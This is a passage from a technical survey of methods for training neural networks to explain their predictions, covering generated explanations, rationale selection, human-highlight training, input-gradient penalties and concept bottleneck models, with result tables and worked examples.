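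The table compares the two studies. The figures for photographs are the average accuracy on the three labels. In both studies, the researchers graded the explanations by hand.

| Method | Text: accuracy | Text: correct explanations | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: relevant explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01 | – | 72.52 | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96 | 34.68 | 73.0 | 20 |
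| Explain, then predict | 81.59 | 49.8 | 69.4 | 35 |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71 | 64.27 | – | – |

Answering first did not measurably reduce accuracy with photographs either, while explaining first reduced it by about three points. The explanations were worse than those for text at every step, unsurprisingly given the training data. In one example, the explain-then-predict system generated an irrelevant sentence of the "Just because" type, and the second network correctly classified the pair as neutral.

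*e-ViL* (2021) describes an attempt to repair the dataset, mostly with automatic filters. One filter removed explanations that mention synonyms or rephrasing, which make sense only when the premise is a sentence. Others removed pairs whose labels didn't fit the photograph's other captions. The new training set was about a quarter smaller. Annotators judged that 82.8 per cent of its explanations justified the answer at least weakly, compared with 91.4 per cent for VQA-X. The higher score for VQA-X means less than it seems to, because many of its explanations are trivial. For the answer "surfing", a sentence about riding a wave on a surfboard is easy to guess without seeing the picture.

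### Reasons from a fixed list

Many decisions need only a small number of standard reasons. A supervisor training a new loan officer might explain each rejection as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt", and the officer learns to reuse those reasons. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to machine learning. Its simplest method merges each decision with its reason into a single class, such as "reject: too much existing debt". Any ordinary classifier can learn these classes, and a short program splits the result back into a decision and a reason. Checking the reason is then as easy as checking the decision, and nobody has to grade sentences.

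The first test used 4,520 positions from noughts and crosses. A program chose each move by four rules in order: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise threaten, otherwise take an empty square. The rule used was the reason for the move, so nine squares and four reasons made 36 classes. A small network trained on the moves alone chose the right move 96.5 per cent of the time. When trained on the reasons as well, it chose the right move 97.4 per cent of the time, and got both the move and the reason right in 96.3 per cent of positions. The test set was a tenth of the positions, so adding the reasons gave about four more correct moves.

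In the second test, on about 10,000 loan applications, accuracy rose from 99.2 to 99.6 per cent, and the reasons were 99.4 per cent accurate. Hind and colleagues had generated the reasons from two short rules that predicted actual repayment with 72 per cent accuracy, then changed the repayment labels that conflicted with the rules. The figures therefore measure how well the classifier rediscovered the rules, not how well it could predict who would repay. Even a correct reason is a second prediction rather than a record of what the classifier relied on.

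Results on messier data were mixed. In *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, members of the same team used 2,600 photographs of skin lesions, with three possible diagnoses. A person without medical expertise had sorted the photographs into 47 groups of similar-looking lesions, and each photograph's group served as its explanation. A network trained only on the diagnoses was 70.5 per cent accurate. The researchers also trained networks to predict both diagnosis and group, using nine weights for the explanation loss. Eight were less accurate than the diagnosis-only network, and the best reached 71.5 per cent, or six more correct diagnoses in a test set of 600.

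The researchers got a better result, 73.3 per cent, by using the groups differently. They trained a network to place lesions from the same group close together and lesions with different diagnoses far apart, then diagnosed each new lesion from its nearest neighbours in the training set. The neighbours can serve as evidence for the diagnosis, but the network named the right group only about a third of the time, less often than a network trained on the groups alone.

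Fixed lists may also need far fewer explanation labels. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, removed the reasons from 90 per cent of their training examples. They trained one model on the remaining tenth to fill in the missing reasons, then trained the main model on the completed set. Accuracy fell only slightly for most of the classifiers. Simple rules had again produced all the reasons, and a model can learn a simple rule from few examples, so learning from real loan officers' reasons might take more labels.

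### Linking the explanation to the rating

Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, tried to tie the explanation to the answer during training, without making the answer depend on it. Their model reads a product review, predicts the star rating, and writes three short comments on the good points, the bad points and the product overall. The researchers first train a separate classifier to predict the rating from comments written by people. During the main training, this classifier reads the model's comments, and the probability it gives the correct rating is compared with two others, its own probability from the human comments and the model's probability from the review. If the classifier gives 0.4 from the model's comments and 0.6 from the human ones, and the model gives 0.5 from the review, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. Their sum, 0.3, increases the loss for that review by 30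 per cent. Accuracy over nine possible ratings rose to 43.7 per cent, from 42.6 for a baseline model that also wrote comments, so the gain comes from linking comments to ratings and not from adding explanations. Judges preferred the new model's comments in 51 per cent of comparisons and the baseline's in 42 per cent. The human comments needed no annotators because the reviewers had already published them, but few tasks come with ready-made explanations. The method also rewards comments that suggest the same rating as the prediction, even if they don't describe what led to it.

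### Nearly free in accuracy, expensive in data

By 2020, the evidence suggested that a network could learn to justify its answers with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as somebody supplied the explanations. The evidence on accuracy came mainly from networks that answer first, or that produce the answer and the reason together. Camburu and colleagues had also picked their settings for label accuracy alone, and left other trade-offs between accuracy and explanation quality to future work. They showed that a network can learn to write mostly incorrect explanations without losing accuracy. It was still unclear how much accuracy a network would lose by learning to write good ones, though the loss was two or three points in the explain-then-predict results.

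Most of the film annotators in the 2007 highlighting study took about twice as long when they marked their evidence, and writing a sentence is harder than marking one. Hind, Wei and Zhang nevertheless cite that study and the 2016 one as evidence that explanations add negligible work. VQA-E, a dataset from 2018, reduced this work by using software to produce explanations for answers to questions about photographs, but these were worse than human-written ones. According to *e-ViL*, people accepted only 66.5 per cent of them as support for the answer. A model trained on them came within three points of that figure, which left little more to learn from the dataset.

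Newer models predict labels more accurately, but it is less clear that their explanations are better. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 Vision, a general model for images and text, reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on photograph-and-sentence pairs after further training, compared with 80.9 per cent for an earlier model trained to explain its answers. Llama's explanations scored 89.16 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to people's explanations, but the score was almost the same when the researchers replaced the photographs with black rectangles. Like BLEU in 2018, the score does not show whether an explanation is based on the picture or only sounds as if it is.

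Explanation data have become cheaper. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) used a model to write the training rationales for 100,000 photograph-and-sentence pairs. The researchers also tested the human-written rationales in A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs. Two models given these rationales along with the questions answered almost perfectly. The researchers take this as a sign that the rationales fit the answers well, but rationales that contained the answers would have produced the same result.

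## From 2016: networks trained to highlight their evidence

A highlight can influence a network's answer if the network has to work from the highlighted words alone, whereas a sentence written after the answer can't have influenced it. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a network on this principle and trained it without any marked evidence. Other researchers trained neural networks on highlights from people, as Zaidan and colleagues had done with a simpler classifier in 2007. Using human highlights costs more, but it gives people some influence over what the network treats as evidence.

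### A selector and a predictor

The design of Lei and colleagues has two parts. The selector reads the whole text, gives each word a probability of being kept, and then draws at random to decide which words to keep. The predictor receives only those words and gives the answer. Training lowers the average cost of the selections that the selector might draw:

$$\|\mathrm{pred}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

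Here x is the text, and z has a 1 for each kept word and a 0 for each dropped one. The first term is the squared difference between the predictor's answer and the correct answer y. The second penalises every kept word, which favours short highlights. The third penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Suppose the selector keeps three neighbouring words in the middle of a review. That selection has two switches, while three scattered words would have six. With λ₁ at 0.0003 and λ₂ at twice that, as in some of the experiments, the penalty is 0.0021 for the neighbouring words and 0.0045 for the scattered ones. The difference of 0.0024 is large enough to matter because the best predictor had an average squared error of only 0.0087, even with the full text.

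### Why training is unstable

The reviews in these experiments averaged 145 words, which allows more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Training can only sample a few of them, so Lei and colleagues used the same kind of reinforcement learning as Hendricks and colleagues. But the whole selection gets a single score. If a good selection contains "ruby", "red" and "the", training makes all three words more likely to be selected, and it takes many samples to show that "the" contributed nothing. The estimated gradient therefore varies a lot from one sample to the next.

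The selector and the predictor also depend on each other. An untrained predictor makes errors whatever words it receives, so its errors are a poor guide for the selector, and a poor selector gives the predictor little to learn from. The highlights were bad for the first few passes through the data and then improved. Some runs never recover. In the experiments in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, training failed to converge on one of six datasets with this method and on three with a later variant.

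A common remedy is the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to each word's score and passes the result through a smooth function that pushes it towards 0 or 1. Because this function has a gradient, training can use the prediction error to adjust each word's score directly. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) retrained the model of Lei and colleagues this way to make convergence faster and more stable. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) also uses the trick.

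### Beer reviews and technical questions

Lei and colleagues tested their network on reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where people rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. They trained it using only those ratings as labels. For 994 other reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence describes, so the researchers could check whether the highlighted words came from sentences about the right aspect. The table gives the percentage that did. The network highlighted about 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent each for smell and palate.

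| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Network that weights words but sees them all | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The ratings were also nearly as accurate as those of a network that read the whole review. However, the test is lenient, because any selected word in the right sentence counts as correct. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds that often only one sentence covers a given aspect, so a selector can score well just by recognising the topic.

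Training without marked evidence also required selecting the reviews. People who like a beer's smell usually like its palate too, so a network trained on their ratings can't easily learn which words describe which. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen because their ratings for different aspects diverged more.

In a second test, the network searched for similar questions on a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Mean average precision, a ranking score, was 53.0 with the full body of each question and 54.6 with about 12 per cent of the text. Titles written by people gave a better score, 60.0.

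### What a highlight can hide

This design guarantees that the predictor never receives the dropped words. Someone who disputes an answer therefore knows which words it was based on, and can object that something relevant was left out or that the answer doesn't follow from those words.

But the selector has read the whole text, so its choice of words can also carry information. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an extreme example, in which the selector keeps only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then answer correctly from the word's position alone. Because the highlight is short and the prediction error is low, training does not correct this. The highlight does not explain the decision, even though the predictor saw only the highlighted word.

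Real highlights can come close to this. One review described a cloudy beer that looked "pretty gross", like swamp water. When the researchers gave the selector a predicted label as an extra input, the selector kept little more than the word "looks" and two uses of "no".

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* measured how much the positions of the kept words reveal about the model's answer. A separate classifier was given only those positions, not the words, and predicted the answer. With the method of Lei and colleagues, it was right for 69 per cent of film reviews and 41 per cent of news articles, compared with 50 and 25 per cent by chance. On a medical dataset it did no better than chance. Above-chance accuracy doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. For example, if favourable reviews end with a verdict more often than unfavourable ones, then highlighting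 the verdict as evidence would also make the positions informative. When the selector and predictor were trained separately, the figures fell to 54 and 35 per cent, so training them together probably accounts for part of the effect.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, also trace the problem to training the two parts together. They instead train a predictor to estimate the answer from any subset of the input, which makes it harder for the selector to encode the answer in its choice of inputs.

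*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead adds a third network, which tries to predict the answer from the words left out of the highlight. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c is the third network's loss, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max(L_p-L_c+h,\;0)$$

where h is the gap that the trainers want between the two losses. Under the first-word-or-last-word code, nearly all the evidence stays outside the highlight, so the third network does well. With L_p at 0.1, L_c at 0.2 and h at 1, the penalty is 0.9. The selector can lower it only by moving real evidence into the highlight. For the swampy beer, the full system kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". A highlight that contains the necessary evidence and is suitably short minimises the complete loss in theory, but training still relies on random samples and may not find it.

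### Learning from marked sentences

Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, were the first to train a neural text classifier on human rationales. Their network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, x, and estimates the probability that an annotator would mark the sentence as support for a positive label (p_pos) or for a negative one (p_neg). It then adds the sentences together, with the larger of the two probabilities as the weight:

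$$x_{\text{doc}}=\sum_j x_j\cdot\max(p_{\text{pos},j},\,p_{\text{neg},j})$$

A sentence that praises the acting might have a weight of 0.8, and a sentence of plot summary 0.1. The network classifies the document from the weighted sum.

The two tasks share layers, but Zhang and colleagues trained the network on them in sequence, first to recognise rationales and then to classify documents, because alternating between the two didn't work well.

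Four of their five datasets came from medicine. The task was to read a report of a clinical trial, typically about 300 sentences long, and judge whether some part of the trial's design risked biasing the result. Experts who make these judgements already record supporting sentences to let others check their work, so the explanation labels required no separate annotation. On average, there was less than one marked sentence for every three reports. The table compares the network's accuracy with that of a similar network that learned its sentence weights from the document labels alone.

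| Task | Document labels only | With human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.7 | 90.4 |
| Trials: random assignment | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Trials: concealed assignment | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Trials: blinding of patients and staff | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Trials: blinding of outcome assessors | 63.3 | 69.7 |

Rationales raised accuracy most on the last task, which had the fewest reports of the four medical tasks. In *e-SNLI*, by contrast, writing explanations had left accuracy about the same.

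Zhang and colleagues say that the sentences with the highest weights are, by construction, the ones the network relied on most. This guarantee is weaker than the selector's, because every sentence still contributes. If a 300-sentence report has three sentences with a weight of 0.9 and 297 with a weight of 0.02, the three highlighted sentences have a combined weight of 2.7 and the rest have about 5.9.

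### People preferred explanations learned from people

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked crowd workers to compare explanations from the same two kinds of network. The comparison covered the 166 film reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Workers saw two copies of a review, each with one network's three top-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification. At least two reliable workers had to agree.

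The network trained on human rationales was judged better for 43 per cent of the reviews and the network trained without them for 20 per cent, and the two were judged equal for the remaining 36 per cent. The network trained without rationales still beat randomly chosen sentences by 57 per cent to 16. Its highlights included more plot summary and less opinion.

Workers judged how well the sentences supported an answer, so the result is about plausibility. The two networks had similar accuracy, 90.0 and 88.5 per cent, but chose the same top sentence for only 19 per cent of reviews. The comparison does not show which network's highlights better describe how it reached its answer.

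Strout and colleagues also looked at the few reviews that both networks got wrong. The network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other more often highlighted evidence for the right one. There were too few cases to draw a conclusion, but a user might catch a mistake more easily with the second network because its highlights are less persuasive.

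### Choosing evidence and answering together

In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) jointly trained a model to predict the answer and choose the evidence sentences, giving the two losses equal weight. They started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Their version reads the whole document, scores each sentence as evidence, and multiplies the evidence scores into its prediction of the answer.

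The table gives F1 scores out of 100. For evidence, F1 is high only if the model finds most of the sentences that people marked and adds few others. The scores in the first column come from another group's tests of BERT, so small differences from the second column may not mean much.

| Task | Answer, BERT trained on labels only | Answer, joint training | Evidence, joint training | Evidence, no human highlights |
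|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against a document | 90.2 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 56.1 |
| Questions about a passage | 67.3 | 71.0 | 78.3 | 34.8 |
| Film reviews | 90.1 | 87.4 | 73.8 | 50.0 |

Training without explanation labels had a mixed effect on answers but sharply reduced agreement with human evidence. Atanasova and colleagues tried to make up for this with three extra training objectives that need no annotation. The first rewards the model for choosing evidence that leads to the same answer as the full text, and penalises it if the remaining sentences also lead to that answer. The second keeps the evidence scores stable when a few random words are hidden, and the third makes it possible to estimate the model's confidence from those scores. Without human highlights, the three together raised agreement on film reviews to 63.6 but barely helped with the other tasks. Adding the second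 objective to the model trained on human highlights raised its answer score for film reviews from 87.4 to 90.0, which closed the gap with BERT.

The model could select the same evidence as people without needing it. In the claim-checking task, it gave the same answer in 85.1 per cent of cases when it saw only the sentences it had selected, and in the same share when it saw only the others. This is partly because some documents contain several adequate pieces of evidence. The model could also often guess from the claim alone, with an F1 score of 75.6. The first extra objective raised the figure to 97.4 per cent for the selected sentences but lowered it only to 83.6 per cent for the others.

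### Penalising the wrong evidence

Sometimes it is easier to say what a network should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let annotators mark the irrelevant parts of an input and then penalised the network for being sensitive to them. Their loss is

$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

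The first term is the ordinary loss for the answers, where k runs over the possible classes, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. In the middle term, A is 1 where someone has marked input d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called an input gradient, measures how much the network's output would change if that input, such as one pixel, changed slightly. Training therefore pushes the gradients for the marked inputs towards zero. Ross and colleagues did not reward large gradients for relevant inputs, because nobody knows how large they should be, and a network that is already confident may rightly have small ones.

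They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training and 55 per cent on the test. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96 per cent, the same as for a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

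This doesn't have to take many marks. In a simpler experiment with coloured grids, two rules gave the right answer. To get the network to use the one it didn't normally learn, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data. Only 50 marked examples were needed when every training batch included some of them.

λ₁ is hard to choose because held-out data often contain the same misleading clue as the training data, so testing on them can't show whether the penalty has worked. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. They also describe a version for when nobody knows what to mark, in which they train one network, mark whatever it relied on as forbidden, and train another. On the digits, the second network already no longer relied on the squares. A person still has to decide which network has the best reasons.

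### Differentiating twice

Training with this penalty takes more compute because the loss contains a gradient. The program has to work out how the output responds to each pixel, and then how that response would change with each parameter. Suppose a network has a single input x, two parameters a and b, and the output abx. The program first differentiates the output with respect to x, which gives the input gradient ab and so a penalty of a²b². To find how to adjust a to reduce the penalty, it then differentiates the penalty with respect to a, which gives 2ab².

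By a rough count, the penalty doubles the computation in each training step. If one pass from input to output takes one unit, sending gradients back through the layers and parameters takes about two more, so an ordinary step takes about three. With the penalty, the forward pass still takes one unit, an extra pass back to the input takes about one more, and differentiating through both takes about four, for a total of about six. The program also has to store more intermediate results. The finished network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

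Ross and colleagues timed single explanations but did not measure how much longer training took. On a laptop, computing an input gradient for one digit took 0.000045 seconds. LIME, a post-hoc method that tests many altered copies of the input, took 1.54 seconds, about 34,000 times as long. Input gradients are therefore fast enough to compute for every example at every training step, which would be impractical with LIME.

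### Better predictions without better heatmaps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that when a network improved on chest X-rays, its heatmap often didn't, although it should have if the network had improved by no longer using the wrong evidence. In one task, 90 per cent of the training images with an enlarged heart came from one of two image collections, and in the test images the pattern was reversed. In the other task, the network had to diagnose pneumonia, and the misleading clue was the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

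The researchers compared several ways of directing a network to the right region. Masked training shuffles the pixels outside that region. ActDiff feeds the network both the full image and the shuffled one, and penalises differences between its internal responses. GradMask, like the method of Ross and colleagues, penalises input gradients outside the region. In the table, AUC is the chance that the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overlap is the area the heatmap and the correct region share, divided by the total area they cover together.

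| Method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff gave the best predictions, although its overlap was slightly below that of ordinary training. GradMask had the best overlap, but its predictions were no better than guessing. In the heart task, both methods improved both predictions and heatmaps, so the two are sometimes related. Viviano and colleagues conclude that a heatmap is an unreliable way to tell whether a network has learned a misleading clue.

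These methods can also worsen performance when there is no misleading clue to remove. In tests without one, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task. GradMask's AUC stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training's on both.

There are several possible replies to the study's doubts about heatmaps. Viviano and colleagues point out that a network may learn a pattern inside the correct region and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere, and that the region may itself contain misleading clues. They used small datasets with extreme differences between training and test images, and they ask for wider tests before concluding that heatmaps and generalisation are unrelated. In the heart task, the "correct region" was only a circle that cut off the edges of the image, so overlap with it is a crude standard. A poorly matched weight on the penalty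 of Ross and colleagues could also explain some of the weak results. Viviano and colleagues tried weights of up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because the two set-ups scale their losses differently.

### Random words as a control

Models such as BERT contain attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of a text. Many researchers have trained these weights to match human highlights by adding a loss that penalizes mismatches. *ER-Test* compared several such losses and found that only one significantly improved performance on out-of-distribution data. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a control that earlier studies had lacked. Some models were trained to attend to the words people had highlighted, and others to the same number of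 randomly chosen words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible.

The tasks were judging sentiment and detecting hate speech and a writer's stance, and the data included the film reviews from 2007. Training the attention weights often improved accuracy, especially with only 100 or 200 training examples, but training them on random words often helped about as much as using human highlights. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the extra loss acts as noise that stops the model from memorising its training data. To check, they shuffled the labels so that the model could fit them only by memorising. Ordinary models began to memorise the labels after about 70 to 100 steps, while models trained with human highlights or random words did not.

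This casts doubt on earlier gains from attention training on small datasets. It is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues, whose datasets had 1,800 to 11,500 documents, although they didn't test random sentences either.

Human highlights did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong misleading clue. The researchers took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, so that sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and those in negative reviews in question marks. When 75 per cent of the reviews contained this clue, an ordinary BERT model had an F1 score of 0.55 on unaltered reviews. One form of attention training raised this to 0.83 with human highlights but only to 0.57 with random words. However, the model trained on human highlights still scored only 0.01 on test reviews with the punctuation reversed. DeBERTa, a newer model, was less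 easily misled and scored 0.88 on the unaltered reviews without attention training.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each word contributed to an answer. Training the attention weights on human highlights didn't bring the SHAP scores closer to those highlights. Even where the highlights had clearly made a model less dependent on punctuation, SHAP did not show the change. Either the training alters the model's decisions only subtly, or SHAP is not sensitive enough to detect it.

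## From 2018: predicting concepts on the way to the answer

A highlight over a grebe's head shows where the evidence is, but not whether the colour of the eye or the shape of the beak mattered. A concept is more specific because it stands for a single property. A network that predicts concepts and then predicts its answer from them is another explain-then-predict design, but its explanation is a list of scores instead of a sentence. The network can learn its own concepts without annotation, but people then have to work out what each one means. It can also learn named concepts from labels, but this takes far more labels than the main task does.

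### Concepts that nobody named

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Such a model is easy to read but too simple for photographs. Their self-explaining neural network keeps the sum but uses networks to produce both the features and the weights:

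$$f(x)=\sum_{i}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here h_i(x) is the score for concept i in the input x, and θ_i(x) is the weight of that concept for this input. The scores and weights together are the explanation.

The network learns the concepts without anyone labelling them. One term in the loss rewards it if a second network can rebuild the input from the concept scores, so the scores have to preserve most of the information in the input. The training also favours using few concepts per input. To find out what a concept means, people look at the training examples that score highest on it. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, mostly in 7s.

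The changing weights are a risk. If every concept score were always 1, the weights would do all the work and the model would be as opaque as any other network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty:

$$\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^h_x(x)\big\|$$

The first term measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. J measures how the concept scores respond, so the second term is how the output would respond if the weights stayed fixed. Suppose a concept has a score of 2 and a weight of 3, so it contributes 6. A slight change to the picture raises the score to 2.1. If the weight stays at 3, the contribution rises to 6.3, as a positive weight suggests it should. But if the weight drops to 2.5, the contribution falls to 5.25, and the explanation was misleading. The penalty discourages such shifts in the weights. Like the penalty of Ross and colleagues,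 it requires the training program to differentiate twice.

Accuracy fell only slightly, at least on easy tasks. On the digits, it was 99.1 per cent without the penalty and 98.7 per cent with the strongest one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it was 78.6 per cent, which the researchers describe as on a par with models of that size.

### From image to concepts to answer

Concepts that a network learns without concept labels may not match the ones experts use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trained a self-explaining network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, then tried to predict ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, from its concept layer. The average error was 0.68, on a scale where always guessing the mean would give about 1. Predictions from an ordinary network were equally accurate, while networks trained on radiologists' concept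 labels had errors of about 0.53.

Those last networks were concept bottleneck models. One part, g, turns the image into concept scores, and another part, f, turns the scores into an answer. Since f never receives the image, it can use only the information in the scores. Trainers can convert almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by giving one layer as many units as there are concepts and adding an explanation loss that compares each unit with its concept label. Once trained, the network needs no concept labels.

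Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. As a result, f encounters g's mistakes only when the finished model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

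$$\sum_n\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_n)),\,y_n\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_n),\,c_{nj}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss for the answer y, and the second sums the losses for the concepts c. The weight λ applies to the explanation loss, whereas α in the general formula for joint training applied to the label. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ, it approaches sequential training.

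The table shows the errors on new images. For knee grades, which run from 0 to 3, it gives the root mean square error. For birds, it gives the percentage of images assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee X-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
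| Concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not increase error and may have reduced it slightly. On the bird task, it increased error by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than 6 without. The network in the last row predicts concepts in a separate branch and doesn't use them for the answer. It made the fewest mistakes on birds, so the concept labels were useful for training, but forcing the answer to depend on the concepts increased error by more than the labels had reduced it.

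The bottleneck helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7 per cent of the time, and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. Many species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

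### Correcting a concept by hand

A person who disagrees with a predicted concept can change it and let the model recompute its answer. Suppose a bottleneck model with three concepts gives a photograph of a western grebe 0.2 for "red eye", 0.9 for "white neck" and 0.3 for "hooked beak". It scores two species:

- grebe = 3 × red eye + 1 × white neck − 2 × hooked beak = 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.9
- albatross = −1 × red eye + 1 × white neck + 2 × hooked beak = −0.2 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.3

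The model answers "albatross". A birdwatcher notices the red eye in shadow and changes that concept's value from 0.2 to 1. The grebe score rises to 3.3 and the albatross score falls to 0.5, so the model now correctly answers "grebe". The birdwatcher didn't have to know the species. The same edit wouldn't change the answer of a network that predicts concepts as a side task, because its answer doesn't depend on them.

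Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true concept labels. On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten were correct, because f had been trained on true concepts. But a joint model trained with λ at 0.01 instead of 1 did slightly worse when given the true concepts.

Correcting the predicted bird concepts also improved the independent and sequential models, but not the joint model, which was the most accurate of the three. The joint model's f takes raw scores that have no fixed value for "present", so the researchers substituted a high or low score from the training data. When they gave f probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections worked better, but the error before correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. They note that their bird results are optimistic,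 because real experts make mistakes about concepts too.

### Where the bird labels come from

Crowd workers without expert knowledge supplied the bird collection's roughly 3.7 million attribute labels. Only one worker made each label, and workers disagreed over similar options, such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the 312.

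After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. The roughly 670,000 concept labels on the 5,994 training photographs therefore repeat the 22,400 entries of a table of 200 species and 112 concepts. An expert with a field guide could fill in this table with fewer than four judgements per training photograph, so labelling concepts by species can take far less work than the original annotation. But the table leaves out differences between males and females, and it gives a leg colour even for photographs where the legs are out of sight. Later methods get concept labels from other models.

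The knee X-rays have labels for each image. A sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of them matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. This approach needs fewer X-rays, but not necessarily fewer judgements. With ten concept grades and one overall grade per image, labelling a quarter of the images would take 2.75 times as many judgements as giving every image only an overall grade. The actual number was smaller because radiologists graded most concepts only in patients with signs of arthritis, and the researchers entered zeros for the rest. Koh and colleagues point out that extra grades may still be the cheaper option when a doctor has to read the image anyway.

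### Accuracy that the concepts can't explain

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-wide labels in this bird collection, usually called CUB, matched the original labels for individual photographs in only about 82 per cent of cases. A network that reported exactly what each annotator saw would therefore score about 82 per cent for concept accuracy. Bottleneck models score about 95 per cent, which they can reach only by predicting what is typical of the species, even when it isn't visible.

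The researchers also trained classifiers to identify species from the original concept labels alone. The best was right 37.5 per cent of the time, while a joint bottleneck model working from photographs was right 72.6 per cent of the time. The 37.5 per cent isn't a strict limit, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label can't record how red a wing is. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the concept scores may contain other information.

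To find out, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the picture could influence each feature in the network. They trained the networks only on concepts, then tested how well a simple classifier could name the species from the concept scores.

| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
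| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

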